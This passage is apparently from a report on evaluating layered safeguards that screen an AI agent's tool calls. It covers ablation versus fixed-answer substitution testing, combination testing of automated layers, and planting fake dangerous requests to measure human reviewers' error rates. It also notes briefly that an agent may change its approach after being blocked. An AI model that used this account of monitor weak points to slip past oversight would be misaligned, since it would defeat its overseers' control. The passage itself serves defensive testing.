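Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this problem in a four-stage system that screens an AI agent's calls to outside tools. One stage judges borderline inputs, and the system blocks most of what remains unresolved. In tests on 25,000 prompts, switching that stage off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what happened to the inputs it would have judged. Keeping the stage but fixing its answer could change at most 152 decisions.

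For a failure count, the tester should therefore leave the safeguard connected and replace its answer with the most dangerous one. The monitors would always answer "harmless", and the reviewer would always approve. Such tests seem to be rare. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that, of 19 layered defences, 16 had had their layers measured by removing or isolating parts. None had been tested by substituting a fixed answer, and only one had been tested with every combination of layers.

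The human reviewer is the hardest part to test. Showing a success rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts with no successes, and a person spending two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours to review them. The company can test the automated layers separately by recording each layer's decision on every attempt in a single run, then calculating the results for every combination of layers.

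The company can test the reviewer by placing fake dangerous requests among the real flags, as Anthropic did with its testers, and making sure that approving one has no effect. Sixty such requests without a wrong approval would support a claim that the reviewer's error rate is below 5 percent. The company should still run some tests of the complete system, because a reviewer may depend on a monitor's explanation, and an agent may change its approach after being blocked.
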